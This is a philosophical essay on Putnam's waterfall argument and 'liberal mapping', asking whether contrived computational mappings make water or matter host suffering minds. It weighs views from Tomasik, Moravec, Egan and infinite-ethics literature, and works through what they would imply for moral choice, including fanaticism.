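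Tomasik avoids this problem because he thinks we attribute consciousness to physical systems, with no definite fact behind the attribution. On the website Reducing Suffering, he imagines a "sentience classifier", a program that takes a description of a physical system, such as an aphid on a lettuce leaf or one minute of a solar flare, and returns an emotion and a value, perhaps "joy" and +100. Its builders can train it on examples, but because there is no further fact to check the results against, they have to choose the correct answers themselves, using what people say about their experiences, the trade-offs people make, and their own intuitions.

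If Tomasik is right, the analogy with tables holds completely, and Percy's complaint is weaker. On his view, when I change my mind about whether you are conscious, I change only what I attribute to you, and your brain stays the same. But two careful people could also build classifiers that disagreed about whether you were in pain, and neither would be wrong. Anyone who thinks you would know whether you were in pain has to reject this view. They can still keep premise 1, but only with an objective account of what brains compute.

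### Whether moral status can depend on context

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel argues that it would do no harm if every sufficiently complicated system implemented every computation. He compares computing with counting. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that if you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, they need to know whether to count the cards or the packs. The same pile is one pack, 52 cards or 104 half-cards. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we ask how many cards there are, only one answer is right.

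Curtis-Trudel says that a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a computational value to each group. Putnam's construction uses a different scheme for each automaton. If we keep to one scheme, we can make predictions that may turn out false.

His example is a laptop that sorts lists. To sort n items, selection sort takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n², while mergesort, a faster method, takes a number proportional to n log n. For a thousand items, that is about a million steps compared with about ten thousand. If the laptop implemented both methods in the same sense, we couldn't explain why it was slow. We can explain it because the laptop implements only selection sort relative to the scheme its engineers use.

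The right scheme depends on what we are trying to build or explain. Curtis-Trudel admits that a scheme suited to computer chips might not apply to brains. Brains would then compute nothing under that scheme, and computers might compute nothing under a scheme suited to brains. He accepts that scientists will occasionally talk past one another as a result.

Treating computation as relative to an interpretive scheme seems to do little harm in science, but it raises a problem for moral status. When we count the cards in Frege's pile, it is still true that the pile contains one pack, even though that doesn't answer our question. Likewise, if a waterfall implements a mind in agony relative to some scheme, and implementing that mind is enough for agony, then the agony exists even while we are using another scheme. An engineer may have no reason to consider that agony, but it is surely relevant to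 whether anything in the water is suffering.

We could stipulate that suffering depends only on the schemes brain scientists use. This would exclude waterfalls, which have no neurons or firing rates. It might also exclude a perfect digital copy of someone's brain, for reasons that have more to do with brain scientists' interests than with the copy. A company that owned simulated workers could likewise prefer a scheme that interprets its computers as only processing invoices.

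Legal status can vary like this, since the same person may be an adult in one country and a minor in another. But a moral patient's welfare matters for its own sake, so it can't depend on what other people want to explain. The problem disappears if some schemes are privileged regardless of anyone's purposes, but this returns us to restricted mapping. Curtis-Trudel takes no position on whether such schemes exist.

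### What each side gives up

If premise 1 is false, the waterfall argument fails even if mappings are easy to find. But we also lose the main reason for moral concern about people who exist only as programs. The philosopher Gordon McCabe, whom Johnson quotes, argues that a simulation can't be more than an electronic process in a computer's circuits. On that view, Moravec's patient is gone once the doctors have replaced the last of her brain with a program, even if the program produces reports that she feels fine.

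Searle and Lerchner allow that a machine with the right physical properties could have experiences, but hold that its program alone gives us no reason to think it does. Tomasik's survey shows that the details of a theory determine which systems it includes. A theory that identifies pain with the firing of particular nerve fibres excludes every digital emulation, however exact. A functionalist who insists on biological inputs and outputs might include a person with an artificial brain in a living body, but not a complete emulation. Only a functionalist who allows any inputs and outputs would include both.

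Denying premise 1 leaves open whether the water feels anything. A panpsychist who thinks that matter has experiences of its own could reject every computational theory and still attribute some experience to a waterfall. But that experience would depend on the water itself, and contrived mappings would add nothing to it.

People who keep premise 1 can include simulated people in their moral concern, but they have to find a way to exclude the minds in the waterfall. The approaches we have seen have problems. If we add counterfactual conditions, whether a system is in pain can depend on gears that never move. If we weight the interpretations, we have to choose a language for describing them, and we may still have obligations to protons.

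People who deny that computation is enough for experience have to answer Chalmers's argument about replacing someone's neurons with chips one at a time. If each chip does its neuron's job, the patient keeps saying that nothing has changed, and it is hard to say when her experience stops. Bishop has particular difficulty rejecting this argument, because he adapted it to delete the unused branches of a robot's program. He can reply that those branches were doing nothing, whereas the neurons were active and the chips that replace them are physically different. But he would still have to explain why that physical difference would affect the patient's pain.

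## What the argument would imply for action

Suppose all these replies fail and the minds in the waterfall are real. They may feel far more joy and pain than humanity does, but it doesn't follow that anyone should act differently. In an ethics that adds up welfare, one act is better than another because of the difference it makes to welfare, and we may be unable to affect these minds.

Let H(a) be the total welfare of ordinary minds, those of humans and other animals, if someone does act a. Let B be the total welfare of the minds that we can find only through arbitrary mappings. If B is finite and the same whatever we do, then the difference between act a and act b is

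(H(a) + B) − (H(b) + B) = H(a) − H(b).

For example, suppose that H would be 10 million with a vaccination campaign and 7 million without it. If B is −10⁵⁰, the world is dreadful either way, but the campaign still makes it better by 3 million, so the waterfall has no effect on the choice even though it outweighs humanity in the total.

There is good reason to think B would stay the same, because Putnam's construction requires only that the water never repeats a state. If we dam the river or boil the water, the molecules will still pass through a series of different states, and for any mind we choose, some mapping will match that series to it.

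It is harder to see why B would be finite, since the number of mappings is unlimited. Unification might keep the total finite, but then H isn't separate from B, because the water already contains all our own experiences. For B to be finite, constant and separate from H, we would need a special assumption, such as that every kilogram of matter carries a fixed amount of this welfare whatever it is doing, and that our acts only move matter around.

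### Infinite totals

In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom discusses worlds that contain infinite amounts of both good and bad. We can affect only a finite amount, and in standard arithmetic adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite quantity the same, so we seem unable to change the value of such a world. *Infinities in Ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example that if the universe contains infinitely many whales, it will contain infinitely many whether or not we save the ones on Earth.

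People who reject liberal mapping may have this problem too. Wilkinson notes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that, according to current physics, the universe is probably infinitely large and contains infinitely many events that matter morally. If the universe contains infinite value, total utilitarianism seems to imply that none of our options is better than any other. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) raise the same difficulty in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* for longtermism, which gives great weight to our effects on the distant future. So infinite totals alone are a weak objection to liberal mapping.

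But some solutions that might work for an infinite universe don't work for a bucket. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* treats expansionism as the leading proposal. Expansionists add up local value in a particular order, such as distance from some point, and compare the running totals. If act a makes one person better off by 2 and changes nothing else, every running total that includes this person is 2 higher after a. But distance can't order the minds in a single bucket, so the running total is unusable as soon as it reaches the bucket.

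Another proposal uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is one of them, ω + 5 is greater than ω + 3. We could set B to ω and compare acts by their effects on H, as in the finite case. But we would need a reason to assign the waterfall the same infinite number whichever act we choose.

We could also avoid totals and compare the two outcomes mind by mind. Suppose the waterfall contains infinitely many minds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a welfare of +1. There is also one human, whose welfare will be 5 if we do a and 3 if we do b. If we pair each waterfall mind after a with the same mind after b, they cancel out, and a is better by 2. But we could instead pair mind 1 after a with mind 5 after b, mind 2 with mind 6, and so on, so that every mind after a has a partner but minds 1 to 4 after b are left over. Their welfare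 adds 4 to b, so b seems better by 2.

The first pairing is clearly more sensible because it pairs each mind with itself, but it assumes that we can identify a mind across the two outcomes. The water passes through different states after a and after b, so we find "the same" mind through two different mappings, and the two have only the computation in common. That should be enough for someone who accepts premise 1. This approach is probably the best way for someone with an infinite B to keep caring about ordinary people, but it replaces the sum in premise 5 with a comparison of differences. Bostrom warns that attempts to repair theories that add up value are only partly effective and can weaken the intuitions that made those theories attractive.

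### If the suffering exists already

If every possible mind exists in any bucket of water, and unification is true, so that repeating an experience adds nothing, then the total already includes the experience of being tortured for an hour. Torturing someone would give that experience another physical basis without adding any pain. H would no longer affect the total, which would be the same after every act, however cruel.

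Moravec accepts something close to this, although he argues from Platonism and doesn't count experiences. If a simulation is only a way of looking at a world that exists anyway, and humans and robots are also only images of such worlds, then mistreating a person seems no worse than choosing a cruel action in a video game. He writes of simulated pain that "the suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on." He also says that people who build secure enclosures containing individuals writhing in pain aren't necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters.

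Moravec still thinks we have reasons not to be cruel. Each of us follows a single path through the possible worlds, and our choices select the world we must live in. A reader can forget what happened in a cruel book, but the consequences of physical actions spread and can't be reversed. People who watch a torture simulation might be warped by it, and the tortured minds might escape into data networks or robot bodies. He calls this a potential plague of angry demons. In his view, mistreating people is worse than mistreating fictional characters because it is more likely to harm our own future, not because the people are more real.

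One problem with Moravec's standard is that it makes torture less wrong the better the torturer contains its effects. If someone torments a prisoner in a sealed cell, destroys all the evidence and then takes a drug to forget it, the torture affects no one else's future, so by this standard there is little or nothing wrong with it.

Moravec's position also seems inconsistent. He thinks the alternatives we don't choose are equally real, as are the versions of ourselves in them. If the prisoner's pain doesn't count because it exists in some world whatever we do, then the torturer's ruined future doesn't count either, for the same reason. Moravec could answer that the torturer should care about the particular future they will live through. But the prisoner will also live through a particular future, and it is hard to see why only the torturer's should matter.

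A story that Moravec tells elsewhere makes his conclusion harder to accept. In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) imagines an experimenter who creates a conscious program in a virtual world and builds a translating box to talk with it. The experimenter is killed and the box is destroyed, but the computer keeps running, and nobody suspects that there is a feeling being inside. Later, someone builds a new box from the experimenter's notes, and the program tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the program existed all along because it was observing itself. If it had described constant torment, most of us would wish, for the program's sake, that somebody had stopped the torment years earlier.

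Someone who believes in liberal mapping can avoid the conclusion about cruelty by choosing duplication, because under duplication hurting another person does add pain. But they then have to deal with the infinite totals.

### Running a torture simulation

*Waterfall Ethics*, another LessWrong post, reaches a similar problem by considering an ordinary computer. The poster had been reading Aaronson's 2011 paper and was looking for a way to dismiss the threat that a malevolent superintelligence might simulate copies of the poster being tortured.

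Suppose a one-tape Turing machine simulates someone being tortured. The initial symbols on the tape determine everything that follows. The poster asks whether running the machine does any more harm than writing those symbols, and is inclined to say no, because the torture seems to be part of the structure of what is on the tape. But the same string exists as a mathematical possibility even if nobody writes it down, and it would be silly to think that recognising this possibility tortures anyone. So neither writing the tape nor running it seems to do any harm. The poster also believes that a simulated person's pain is as real as ours, and admits that these answers conflict and probably don't remove the threat.

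Several commenters disagreed with the first step. One pointed out that the tape alone doesn't specify a computation, since a different machine would do something different with the same symbols. We could fix this by also writing a description of the machine on the tape. Another commenter had a better objection. If a scientist freezes a group of people without killing them, what they would do after thawing may already be determined, but they will never do it if the scientist never thaws them. In the same way, the tape determines what pain there would be if someone ran the machine, but there is no pain until someone does.

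This is a good answer for anyone who thinks that running a program requires a physical process whose steps cause one another. Believers in liberal mapping can't use it, because they think that even when the machine is switched off, its atoms pass through all the states of the torture program under some mapping.

Other commenters defended the poster's conclusion. One compared running a simulation to looking through a window, and said that repeating "2 + 2 = 4" a hundred times doesn't make it any more real. Somebody replied that this assumes all logical possibilities have moral weight, which nobody had shown. Another suggested that we can't be responsible for every possible torture simulation, but might be responsible for the ones we run. We ordinarily think about crime this way, holding people responsible only for the murders they commit out of the countless possible ones.

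### Dust

Greg Egan built his science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) around an idea very like liberal mapping. Its main character, Paul Durham, makes a simulated copy of himself and has a computer calculate the copy's mental states out of order. The copy notices nothing strange. Durham comes to believe that the states of a mind can be scattered anywhere in space and time, like dust, without affecting the experience, which would mean that every possible world exists in the dust.

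The experiment could hardly work as Egan describes it. The web page *Dust* objects that nobody could calculate the copy's final state, including its memories, without first calculating the states that produced those memories. Egan agrees in *The Dust Theory*, a 2007 list of answers to readers' questions, that doing so would almost certainly be impossible. He adds that the experiments prove nothing anyway, because the copy's starting state determines what the copy will remember at the end, however the computer does the calculation.

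Readers also asked Egan why his characters pursue their goals if every course of events happens to some version of them. He answered that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. This may explain why some people would keep acting, but it doesn't give them a reason to.

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he has never heard a convincing, purely logical refutation of it. His doubts resemble Stoica's argument from the coherence of our experience. He thinks that if the theory were true, observers surrounded by chaos would be billions of times more common than observers in a world with uniform laws. Smith (2000) had made the same point on a mailing list.

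In *Getting Over Dust Theory*, the poster replies that only observers who remember an orderly world would doubt the dust theory. A commenter answers that one could explain away any observation this way. Others suggest that simple, lawful universes might somehow count for more, which would bring back weighting by simplicity.

Anyone who plans to help or harm someone is relying on regular laws, so they can't consistently use the pure dust theory to decide what to do. If the theory were true, most continuations of the present moment would be chaotic, and bandaging a wound would be no more likely to stop the bleeding than to have some bizarre, unrelated effect.

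Some readers told Egan that scattered states can't form a mind because they don't cause one another. He replied that, according to the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. Even if that is right, a correlation is a pattern that holds across many cases, so a mapping invented to fit a single run doesn't reveal one.

Egan most regrets a different part of the novel, in which his characters allow intelligent life to evolve inside a simulated universe. He came to think that anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. He calls the ideas in Moravec's essay essentially identical to the dust theory, but Moravec thinks that the creators of such a simulation merely look on, whereas Egan thinks that they inflict the suffering.

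### Whether anyone could help

Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, explains why contrived copies of a mind needn't affect its decisions. He imagines a person's brain copied into software, with one copy running in a blue room and two in red rooms. The copies have exactly the same thoughts and can't see the colour of their rooms, but they have to bet on it. If they bet on red, two of the three win.

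Under some mappings, the walls of nearby buildings contain copies of the same person who have had the same thoughts up to now. But we can't use those mappings to predict what the walls will do next, so a person who decides to bet on red can rely only on the software to carry out that decision. We could invent new mappings on which the copies in the walls bet on red and win, but we could do the same if the person had bet on blue. Tomasik therefore recommends concentrating on the systems that robustly implement our choices. He compares this to the advice to act as if you aren't a Boltzmann brain, since a Boltzmann brain's choices would have practically no predictable effects.

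Tomasik's argument concerns copies of the person who is choosing, but we can extend it to other minds. Suppose someone throws a painkiller into a waterfall to relieve a toothache that exists only under a contrived mapping of the waterfall. Afterwards there will be a mapping on which the toothache stops and another on which it gets worse. Both mappings would have been available without the painkiller, so nobody can choose an act that will affect this mind in particular. A commenter on *The Cacophony Hypothesis*, also on LessWrong, makes the related point that we could learn a woman's favourite flavour of ice cream from a computer simulation of her, but not from a pebble that we interpret as simulating her.

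In theories that compare people's claims one at a time, the mind in the worst possible agony may have a very strong claim to help. But nobody can affect its agony, so its claim can't count in favour of one act over another.

None of this shows that the agony is unreal or unimportant. Tomasik relies on giving contrived mappings extremely low weight. He says that someone who identifies equally with the copies in the walls would have little reason to prefer one bet to another. Their choice wouldn't matter to the copies in the walls, but it would still determine how much the copies in the software win.

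### A small chance that the argument is right

Few people are certain that liberal mapping is false. Suppose you give it a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and the waterfall's welfare would be −10⁵⁰ if it were. The waterfall's expected welfare is then −10⁴⁴, which is still far larger in magnitude than anything that happens to human beings. It might therefore seem that you should devote your life to the welfare of waterfalls.

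This is a mistake if no act changes B. The expected difference between acts a and b is

(1 − p)(H(a) − H(b)) + p((H(a) + B) − (H(b) + B)) = H(a) − H(b).

B cancels out whatever the value of p. The result is similar for someone who suspects that all experiences exist anyway and that repetitions add nothing. If that view is true, every act has the same total. The expected difference between acts a and b is therefore (1 − p)(H(a) − H(b)), where p is the probability that the view is true. If p is one in a million, cruelty is 99.9999% as bad as it would otherwise be, and the ranking of acts stays the same.

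An infinite B is a bigger problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite amount is still infinite in expectation. If we gave liberal mapping even a slight probability of being true, we would have no usable expected total for any act. Comparing the outcomes mind by mind would help here too, since the same waterfall minds appear in each outcome and cancel out, however likely they are to exist.

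If the total welfare in matter depends on how much matter there is, or on what it is doing, our acts can change B, and B no longer drops out. For the contrived minds, this makes little practical difference. On the steep weighting formula, even 10¹²⁰ waterfalls contributed almost nothing. If we allow a one-in-a-billion chance that the gentler formula 1/K² is correct, a mapping of 10¹⁵ bits has an expected weight of 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³⁹. The oceans hold roughly 10²⁰ bucketfuls of water. If we count one human-like mind in each bucketful, together they would matter about 10⁻¹⁹ times as much as one human. The figure would be larger if we counted overlapping collections of molecules, or many different minds in each bucket.

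The case is different for simple processes, which dominated the weighted sum. Suppose that a large engineering project would change their welfare by the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives, if they have any welfare. Someone who assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to their having welfare gets an expected change of 10¹⁸ lives, about a hundred million times the number of people on Earth.

We also don't know whether the change would be good or bad. If both are equally likely, the expected change is zero. But the balance would have to be extremely fine. If the probability of a good change were 50.0001% and that of a bad one 49.9999%, the expected value would be

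0.000002 × 10³⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10¹² lives,

which is still 200 times the human population. A guess about whether protons like being pushed apart could then decide whether to build the project.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a guaranteed good, however large, for a tiny chance of something enormous. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that it is hard to refuse such gambles consistently. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This seems a good trade. Each later trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 10,000 trades, you have about one chance in 22,000 of living for 10^10,000 years, and will otherwise die now.

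Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results. It can be reckless and recommend all the trades. It can be timid and at some point recommend turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra welfare matters less and less as the total grows. This would stop simple processes from dominating through sheer numbers. But a theory with a ceiling has a surprising side effect, because B no longer drops out. Suppose that the value of a total welfare T is T/(T + 100), which can never exceed 1. We have to choose between a programme that certainly gives humanity a welfare of 300 and one with an even chance of 0 or 900:

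| | Certain 300 | Even chance of 0 or 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No minds in the waterfall | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Waterfall's welfare is 1,000,000 | 0.999900040 | 0.999900055 |

We should choose the risky programme if there are minds in the waterfall and the safe one if there aren't, even though neither programme affects those minds. A health ministry would therefore have to settle the debate about Putnam's theorem before choosing.

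Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* objects to this kind of dependence, giving the example that our choices could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. It also argues that other ways of avoiding fanaticism make choices absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, and concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. Someone who agrees, and puts no ceiling on value, can again ignore a B that nobody can change. But they have no general reason to ignore the 2 × 10¹² expected lives in the engineering project. To ignore them, they would have to argue that simple physical processes have no welfare at all or that the probabilities of good and bad changes balance exactly.
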